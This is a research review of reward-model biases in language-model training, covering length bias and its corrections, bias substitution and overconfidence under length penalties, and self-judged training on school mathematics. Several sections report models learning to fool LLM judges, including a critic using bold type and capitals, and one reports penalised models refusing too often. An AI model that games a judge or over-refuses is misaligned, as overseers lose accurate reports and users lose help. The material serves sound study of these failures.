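DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, didn't reliably score a concise correct solution above a wrong one, but it usually did once the correct solution was much longer. The four newer models did the reverse. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes or made the solutions harder to follow, in which case some of the lower scores would be fair.

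The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised verbose mathematics but mildly favoured longer chat answers, with a correlation of 0.134. Li and colleagues saw answers double in length on chat. Under the formula Cov(r, L)/β, a correlation of 0.134 is enough to lengthen answers by one standard deviation if the standard deviation of the rewards is about 7.5 times β. With Singhal and colleagues' usual setting of β = 0.04, that requires a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points. The correlation comes from another model's answers, so it can't be used to predict the growth that Li and colleagues measured, but it shows that a weak preference could produce growth on that scale.

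The correlation between reward and length has to be measured among answers to the same request, because GRPO and best-of-N selection compare only those. AllenAI-Llama-8B's rewards had a rank correlation of 0.369 with length across the varied requests of a standard benchmark, but the correlation was slightly negative among chat answers to the same request. The positive correlation may arise because some kinds of request get answers that are both longer and more highly rated.

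Removing the "length direction" from the models' internal states, the same correction used for hedging, narrowed the gap between concise and verbose solutions for all five models. AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for the verbose correct solution rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. Skywork-Llama-8B's rose only from 67.7% to 69.8%, which could be due to chance.

### Where extra length stops paying

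The derivation also assumes that each extra token raises the reward by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training a small network to predict a reward model's scores from answer length alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve was much flatter and in some cases fell slightly.

If the bonus is a curve f(L) instead of bL, the most likely new length is the one that satisfies

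L = μ + σ² · f′(L)/β,

where f′(L) is the slope of the curve at the new length. With a constant slope this gives the earlier result. If the slope falls towards zero, growth slows down and stops near the bend, however weak the KL penalty is. A subtracted penalty that charges every token equally would then be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the reward model further, so that its scores no longer followed the fitted curve. Its accuracy became more even, at 73.6% on test pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and 65.7% where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 70.1% to 69.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, trained by direct preference optimization on the new reward model's choices, wrote answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 when trained on the original model's choices. Its length-controlled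 win rate against the starting policy rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

The curve's bend at 100 tokens is specific to these reward models and their data, and part of the curve may reflect real differences in quality between short and long answers. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, answers already averaged 100 tokens before training and still grew to an average of 230.

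## What happened when a length penalty was added to training

The most direct way to stop answers from growing is to subtract a penalty for each token from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution* and got shorter answers, but the model also became less accurate and more confident. They call the general problem reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias in a reward can lead the model to exploit another feature instead.

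### The experiment

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on requests from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Skywork-Llama-8B again scored the answers, and the reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment tested λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, ten extra tokens lowered the score by 0.8 points. This is a large penalty, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a 0.8-point lead gives a 69% chance of winning a comparison.

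Each trained model then took two tests of 1,000 questions. On TriviaQA, it answered general knowledge questions in its own words and stated the probability that it was right. On MMLU, it only had to pick a letter.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
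| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. MMLU accuracy didn't fall even with the penalty, so a developer who checked only that test would have thought the penalty harmless.

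Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, while average confidence rose by 4. The model became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often and hardly adjusted its stated confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the reward model's bias against hedging. A hedge already lowers the score, and with a length penalty, its extra tokens lower the reward too, so training pushes the model to drop it. They didn't check whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence after training. The explanation also doesn't account for the lost accuracy, because dropping a hedge can't make a right answer wrong. Such a heavy penalty may have damaged the model's written answers in some other way. Refusals to answer would also lower accuracy, but the researchers didn't count them.

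The strength of the penalty may matter a lot. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth, and without a penalty they grew by only 12 tokens. With λ = 4, answers ended up close to their original length, and the 4-point loss of accuracy could be due to chance. The penalty was clearly harmful only at λ = 8, where it made answers shorter than they had been before training. The four runs at that strength varied, though, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 29% to 52%.

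The experiment covered one small model, one reward model and one set of requests, and had no known independent replication as of December 2026. In the nearest comparison, a 2025 experiment cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the models were too cautious and refused too often. The evidence of overcaution consists of examples, without a measured comparison to an unpenalised model. If it holds up, a length penalty can make models overconfident in one setting and overcautious in another.

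### Why correcting one feature changes another

Under the assumptions of the previous section, training shifts the average length of answers by Cov(r, L)/β. The same formula applies to any other feature. If the reward includes a bonus a·L for length, removing it changes the average of a feature F by

−a · Cov(L, F)/β.

The change therefore depends on how length and the other feature vary together in the starting policy's answers.

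Suppose a reward model pays for true quality Q, length L and confident wording C, all measured in standard deviations:

r = Q + 0.5L + 0.5C.

Let β be 1. In the starting policy's answers, length correlates at −0.4 with confidence, because longer answers contain more hedges, and at +0.2 with quality, because they contain more information. Confidence and quality are unrelated. The table shows how far training shifts each average.

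| Feature | With the length bonus | Without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5 | −0.2 + 0.2 = 0 |
| Confidence | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Quality | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 1 |

Removing the length bonus stops the growth in length, as the developer wanted, but confidence rises by 0.5 instead of 0.3, and quality improves by less. The reward for confidence was always 0.5, but the length bonus had partly offset it by favouring longer answers, which contained more hedges.

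Training could exploit features other than confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of Skywork-Llama-8B by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who rewrote answers without changing their length. Of 17 features they tried, 10 raised the reward even though a strong LLM judge disfavored them. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

### The possible outcomes

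Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed, and whether any irrelevant feature changed besides the one the correction targeted.

| True quality after the correction | No other irrelevant feature changed | Another irrelevant feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Successful mitigation | Improvement with substitution |
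| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The worked example is a case of harmful substitution. The researchers classify the λ = 8 runs the same way, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality. This classification depends on the 4-point rise in confidence. Without that rise, the runs would count as overcorrection.

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve on the original reward. Or the feature may carry real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a long answer, in which case no strength of correction will help. Developers can tell which cause applies by trying several strengths.

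### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

Benchmarks for reward models use answers collected in advance. Suppose we list each answer with its original reward, corrected reward, length, confidence and true quality, which developers normally don't know. We could calculate ranking accuracy, correlation with length and every other score of this kind from that list.

The outcome of training also depends on the starting policy, which isn't in the list. Here are four starting policies for the reward model in the example, each trained with and without the length bonus. They differ only in the correlations in their answers.

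| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Improvement with substitution |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | Overcorrection |

The test set, the original reward and the corrected reward are the same in all four rows, so every test score is the same too and can't match four different outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues prove their impossibility result with a construction of this kind. Adding more answers or features to the test set doesn't help, because the missing information is about what a particular policy writes.

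One can distinguish the outcomes by sampling answers from the two trained policies and comparing their average quality and the average of each irrelevant feature. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, but it is true almost by definition, since those averages define the outcomes. In practice, the comparison needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and it can only detect changes in features that someone thought to measure.

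The impossibility result has a partial exception. If the test answers come from the starting policy and β is known, one can estimate what the trained policy would write by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produced.

The proof also doesn't make test scores useless. The paper cites an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with better scores tended to produce better policies, but those with similar scores could still produce quite different ones.

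Scores based on rankings also don't measure the size of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged, but it affects training in the same way as doubling β. A correction that shrinks the rewards can therefore weaken training without changing ranking accuracy.

### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. The first, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all answers and subtracts it from the scores. The second, by Fein and colleagues, removes the "length direction".

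The curve worked very well by the measure it was designed for. Across answers to all the chat requests together, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection depends on the correlation among answers to the same request, so the researchers checked that separately. They also used AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, where 50% means no difference, to compare the answers chosen with the corrected reward against those chosen with the original one.

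| Reward model | Correlation with length, original | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
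| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |

After the curve was subtracted, four of the five reward models preferred shorter answers to the same request, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before, whether for shorter or longer answers. A likely reason is that the curve counts differences between requests as length bias, so subtracting it penalises long answers within each request.

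On school mathematics the error went the other way. Four of the five reward models had almost no length preference among solutions to the same problem, but after the correction all five favoured longer ones. This may be because harder problems get longer solutions and lower rewards. The curve of reward against length would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would give long solutions a bonus. The accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while that of the other four models changed by less than a percentage point.

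Most changes in win rate were small. The largest loss came from removing the direction in AllenAI-Llama-8B, so neither method was reliably safe. The researchers didn't measure confidence or other features of the selected answers, so the losses could come from either overcorrection or substitution.

The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the curve, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the rival method and the team used one standard setting for all five reward models without tuning it. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, length-controlled win rates rose by about 7 to 9.5 points when they used the corrected rewards for direct preference optimization.

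### Thirty published corrections

In the same paper, Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to establish a successful mitigation, as they define it.

- In five works, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of them, the corrections by Huang and colleagues and by Fein and colleagues, the evidence comes from the retest above.
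- Twelve others report better policies but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- The remaining thirteen don't measure how the correction itself affected the quality of a trained policy.

The data balancing by Singhal and colleagues is one of the five because, on RLCD, the policy trained on balanced data won only 44% of comparisons with the policy trained on the original data. Another is a length penalty that Park and colleagues added to direct preference optimization. At one setting, the win rate on a summarisation task fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run.

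The twelve include Liu and colleagues' added pairs and Zhao and colleagues' fitted curve. Their gains may well be real, but no work in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence, so an effect like the one at λ = 8 could have gone unnoticed.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2026) corrects several biases at once, using a method that can also handle complex, non-linear biases. Lamparth and colleagues list it among the thirteen because its results don't separate a reduction in bias from a general improvement on the tasks.

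They recommend trying a corrected reward model on at least two starting policies, with best-of-N selection or a short training run. Developers should then report true quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts). A clean result would still apply only to the listed features.

### Length and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is on that list because it is linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. An LLM judge had labelled each answer by whether it endorsed the poster's behaviour.

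Answers that endorsed the poster were on average 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). This may be because telling people they were wrong takes more explanation. When the same models were asked separately for only a verdict, the verdict had no reliable link to the length of their full answers.

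A length penalty could therefore favour answers that side with the user. It had no clear effect of this kind in the GRPO experiment, where the researchers challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The model switched from a right answer to a wrong one 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, and the differences could be due to chance. The rate was already 65% before training, which may have left little room for an increase. The test also measured whether the model gave way on facts, which is different from endorsing someone's behaviour.

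The link may even be reversed in other settings. Beigi and colleagues, whom the paper also cites, found that a policy trained to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more sycophantic.

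## Training a model on its own verdicts about correctness

A language model can judge its own answers and learn from the verdicts. This saves the cost of human ratings and answer keys, but it works only if the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In a July 2026 experiment on school mathematics, this training raised the share of answers that a model accepted as correct from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

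### The experiment

The experiment used Qwen3-4B and questions from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then graded each answer's correctness from 0 to 1 without an answer key, and 0.5 or more counted as a pass. The strict grading prompt instructed the judge to solve the problem independently and to ignore any instructions hidden in the answer. Direct preference optimization then trained the model to favour passing answers over failing answers to the same question.

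A separate program checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against the answer key. The answers are whole numbers, so there was little doubt about which ones matched. The key never appeared in a prompt and did not influence training, so the model could not learn to exploit this check as it could the judge.

A control run used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the training pairs. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge's pass rate was not inflated in the same way. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from the training method. The small gain also suggests that the model could not have learned much mathematics in this setup, however good the reward.

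### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Let a be the model's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts (the true-positive rate) and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). Then

pass rate = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Subtracting a gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t).

The first term counts the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts the right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts everything (t = f = 1). It can therefore reach 80 points for a model with 20% accuracy, but only 5 points for one with 95% accuracy.

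After training, the judge accepted right answers only about 6 points more often than wrong ones. A pass rate of 93.8% and an accuracy of 20% imply that it accepted about 98.6% of right answers (t) and 92.6% of wrong ones (f). The gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.8 × 0.926 − 0.2 × 0.014 ≈ 0.74, not far below the maximum of 0.80. Solving the first equation for a corrects a pass rate when both error rates are known, but rates measured before training would have given the wrong answer here because training changed them.

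Larger models had the same problem. The next table gives averages over three runs on a sample of 128 test questions, which was slightly easier than the full set. Each model judged itself.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Pass rate after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% → 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 points | 84.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5% → 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 points | 70.1 points |
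| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% → 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 points | 66.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.2% → 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 points | 60.9 points |

The 14-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap, but mainly because it gave fewer wrong answers. Its gap was still 87% of the largest possible, compared with 76% for the smallest model.

### Other judges accept the same mistakes

Other models also accepted more of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers after training. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 48% of them before training and 57% after, and Gemma 3 12B went from 76% to 92%. Because these judges come from other model families, this suggests that the trained model had learned more than the quirks of its own judge. Qwen3-14B accepted 77% of the trained model's errors. Training with the Llama judge instead of the model's own verdicts still left a gap of 40 points.

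A natural next step is to accept an answer only if every judge on a panel accepts it. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% over three runs. In the 55% run, the strictest judge alone accepted 57%, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only two percentage points.

The three judges jointly accepted 55% of the wrong answers, partly because each judge accepted most of them on its own. Three judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have jointly accepted 47%. The other 8 percentage points arose because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers.

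A simple model shows how a shared sense of plausibility produces both effects. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half do not, and that each of three judges accepts a plausible one 90% of the time and an implausible one 10% of the time. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Because they share a sense of plausibility, the rate is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, it rises to 0.9³ = 72.9%. Changing the voting rule does not help much, because more plausible answers are more likely to pass under any rule where an extra vote for an answer can't hurt it.

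Training against the panel gave a similar result. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3%, and accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this training, also accepted more wrong answers (85%, up from 56%).

Judges also share mistakes on answers that no one has trained to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

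k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For these nine, φ was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges are added, the number cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, when independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

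The standard in that test was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for preference judgments, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not remove the shared errors.

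### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked best in the mathematics experiment required the judge to write "My answer:" and a solution before comparing it with the model's answer, which it could still see. The judge accepted the model's answer only if the two matched. On the sample of 128 questions, this reduced the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. The prompt that produced the 71.9% rate had already told the judge to recompute the answer and reject the model's answer if uncertain, so asking for an independent check was not enough.

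A judge that must solve the problem can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when judging this way, so a shared mistake was possible on at most 7% of them. About 80% of the answers it judged were wrong, so the false-positive rate could not exceed 0.07/0.8, or about 9%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong solutions often give different numbers.

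Hiding the model's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. The judge then accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after training. When these verdicts were also used to choose the training pairs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The remedy prevented a false improvement, but accuracy still hardly changed.

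Committing to an answer first may not explain all of the improvement. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first had 2,048 tokens and could use its reasoning mode. The improvement there could come partly from the extra tokens and reasoning. The acceptance rule also changed, from a score to a match between two numbers.

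On programming problems, both kinds of judge had thousands of tokens, and the benefit was smaller. The judges had to choose the best of 16 programs, and hidden tests showed which ones worked. Writing a solution first reduced the gap between an 8-billion-parameter judge's pass rate and the true success rate from 37.8 to 22.7 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

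*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found the same limit on harder material. It compared the verdicts of five LLM judges with those of experts on 1,200 answers to questions on finance, mathematics and reasoning. It measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The figures below are for GPT-4o choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

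| What GPT-4o had to compare with | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The judge's own answer helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, so developers can't rely on this remedy when training a model on problems the judge can't solve.

### When the gap is small

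The mathematics experiment made its model unusually inaccurate. The prompt asked for a short, structured reply and switched off the model's reasoning mode, so a model that could solve 93% of the problems as a judge got only about 20% right. In settings where accuracy was high, the gap was small or absent, as the 1 − a bound requires. The result is therefore a warning about problems near the limit of a model's ability, and doesn't mean that Qwen3-4B is normally unable to judge school mathematics.

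The failure does not always occur, even at low accuracy. In the repeat with Gemma 3 12B, which got about 24% of answers right, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but did not rise in the other two. More answers reached the length limit in the three affected runs, so length may have been part of what the judge rewarded.

The programming test shows that the problem doesn't depend on suppressing reasoning, since Qwen3-1.7B could reason at length before writing each program. When it judged its own work, selecting one program from 16 instead of taking one at random increased the gap from 20 to 58.8 points, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B understated the success rate of the selected programs by 10.6 points with a strict prompt and overstated it by 72.2 points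 with a lenient one.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind report the same pattern in competition mathematics with an LLM judge. The judge's reward kept rising during training, but true accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When they also trained a second model to criticise each solution before the judge ruled on it, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak, recovering about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers.

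The critic also learned to exploit the judge by using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained an irrefutable flaw. The team limited the length of the critic's criticism because accuracy collapsed in early tests without a limit. Such limits may also cut off valid objections.

### Judging without an answer key

Judges also accept too many wrong answers when no one is training on their verdicts. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give credit for incorrect answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of a judge's decisions in some settings, though the typical effect was smaller. The changes generally agreed with human ratings of a subset of the answers.

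Without a reference answer, judges often have only the wording to assess, and confident wording can make a wrong answer seem right. Judges can also score generously. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges that rated one answer at a time and found that their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, apparently because most answers look strong in isolation.

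In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested whether a current frontier model does better. They computed the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from 45,441 experimental records. Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller judges then marked 4,530 answers written by Qwen3-14B, of which 20.4% were correct.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, with key → without | Right answers rejected, with key → without |
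|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% → 11.1% | 2.3% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% → 45.7% | 16.6% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% → 58.0% | 7.3% → 22.4% |

Opus was much less likely than the smaller judges to accept a wrong answer, but it also rejected almost a third of the right ones, so its main fault was sometimes strictness. It was most lenient with answers based on database queries, accepting 46.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 6 to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that retrieved passages of text. As a result, it estimated the database system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%.

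Without an answer key, both Qwen judges wrongly ranked the system that answered from memory alone first of the six. It was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B was grading its own answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3-8B accepted even more of that system's errors (91.3%, against 67.9% for Qwen3-14B).

A pass rate close to the true accuracy doesn't show that a judge is reliable either. When Opus could see the retrieved passages and query results, it reported an overall accuracy of 20.8%, close to the true 20.4%. By the gap formula, the wrong answers it accepted added 0.796 × 8.9 ≈ 7.1 percentage points, and the right answers it rejected removed 0.204 × 33.2 ≈ 6.8, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. If developers had trained a model on these verdicts, both kinds would have gone into the training data.

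### How references mislead judges

A reference answer helps most when a question has only one right answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so that chance gives 0.5. On factual questions, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain was easy to achieve because the correct answers repeated the reference.

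News summaries gave the opposite result. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article to check against, and 70% when it also had a good summary written by a person. A correct sentence can report something that the person's summary leaves out, and the judge seems to have treated such sentences as unsupported even though the article supported them. The result held up in two repeats, but it comes from one judge and one collection of articles.

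References can also bias judges towards answers that resemble them. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave too much credit to answers with the same format as the reference and penalised valid solutions that took a different route. For DeepSeek-V3, adding references raised accuracy by 4.74 points on the original answers, but lowered it by 1.66 points after the researchers altered the worse answers to exploit the reference.

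A wrong reference can be worse than none. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five leading models mark 1,151 answers to physics questions. The models' average marks had an error of 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with a false one, made for example by changing a sign or multiplying a number by ten. The false solution had less effect on the ranking of the answers, lowering the rank correlation with human marks from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77. The prompt told the models to mark strictly against the solution, so some of the added error came from following instructions.

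Judges given a reference answer sometimes ignore it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade only by agreement with the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. With plausible replacements, it fell only to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any test. Ignoring an absurd reference may be sensible, but ignoring a correct one because the judge's knowledge is out of date would cause errors.

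The two results may be compatible, because the false physics solutions looked like ordinary solutions, while the random replacements often made no sense. A judge may therefore follow a wrong reference more readily when it is believable, which is also when a person is least likely to notice the error.

Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-bench, a widely used test, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. In their own experiments, on questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges' average agreement with experts was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. It rose to 0.61 with GPT-4o-written references that people had confirmed were correct, and to 0.69 with references written by experts.

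## Translation metrics that prefer shorter text

Translation metrics that work without a reference tend to give lower scores as a text gets longer, whereas several judges prefer long answers in chat. Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured this in two ways in *Penalizing Length* (2025, revised 2026). When they lengthened a passage by adding correctly translated sentences, every metric gave it a lower score. They also compared shorter and longer translations of the same passage, and found that some metrics leaned towards the shorter one, two had no clear preference and one favoured the longer.

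### How translation errors add up

The human standard behind these metrics is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Professional translators mark every error in a translation and label it minor or major. A minor error usually counts for 1 point and a major one for 5, and the total runs from 0 (best) to 25. Zhang and colleagues convert this to a 100-point scale, where a minor error counts for 4 points and a major one for 20. When *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared automatic metrics with MQM ratings instead of an older kind of human rating, the ranking of the metrics changed completely.

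Because MQM adds up errors, a long text can get a worse score than a short one that has more errors per sentence. Here are two invented translations of different passages:

| Translation | Words | Errors | Total penalty | Penalty per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 minor | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 400 | 1 major, 3 minor | 8 | 2.0 |

A is better by total errors and B by error density. The total better reflects how much repair a text needs, while the density describes a typical stretch of it. Density can mislead when comparing two translations of the same passage, because it rewards padding. If both contain three minor errors but one uses 120 words instead of 100, the longer one has a penalty of 2.5 per 100 words and the shorter one 3.0.

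A flawless translation has an error total and error density of 0 at any length, so adding flawless sentences should leave its score unchanged.

### Adding correct sentences

Zhang and colleagues took documents that professionals had translated from English into ten languages and revised, and treated the translations as error-free. They scored the first segment of each document (one or two sentences), then the first two segments together, and so on up to five.

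MetricX-24 is a neural network trained to predict MQM scores. The AutoMQM metrics are LLM judges that list errors and their severity, and a program calculates the score from that list. The table shows how much each metric's average score fell from one segment to five, from the least affected language to the most.

| Metric | Fall in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
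| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| AutoMQM, Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 2.5 to 9.3 |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B, prompted | 5.4 to 13.5 |

MetricX-24 scored about 80% of the 472 documents lower at five segments than at one. Giving the metric a human reference reduced the drop but did not remove it.

Some of the decline may be fair, because professional translations also contain mistakes. Human translations did not get perfect average scores at WMT25, the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A 4-point fall would be correct if the four added segments contained one minor error between them, which is believable. A 13.5-point fall would require more than three such errors, in text that professionals had already revised. The larger falls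 are therefore good evidence of bias, while the smallest could partly reflect real mistakes.

### Equal translations of different length

Zhang and colleagues varied the length of translations without changing the source by having a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reword each human translation five times. From each set, they took the two versions that MetricX rated best when given the reference. They kept the 1,851 pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 to 1.0 points on the 25-point scale, to exclude near-copies and pairs of clearly unequal quality.

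Two professional bilingual annotators for each language pair then compared the versions without being told which was shorter. The researchers kept a pair of versions only if both annotators judged them equal in quality, which removed 92 pairs and left 1,759. This human check makes the test stronger than the padding tests for chat judges, most of which had no such check.

The table shows how often each metric scored the shorter version higher, counting a tie as half. A metric with no length preference would have a rate of 50%. The brackets give the lowest and highest rates across languages.

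| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% (47.3–63.7) | 51.9% (44.0–63.2) |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% (41.8–57.5) | 60.4% (50.0–75.7) |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% (42.4–59.3) | 53.5% (46.3–68.1) |
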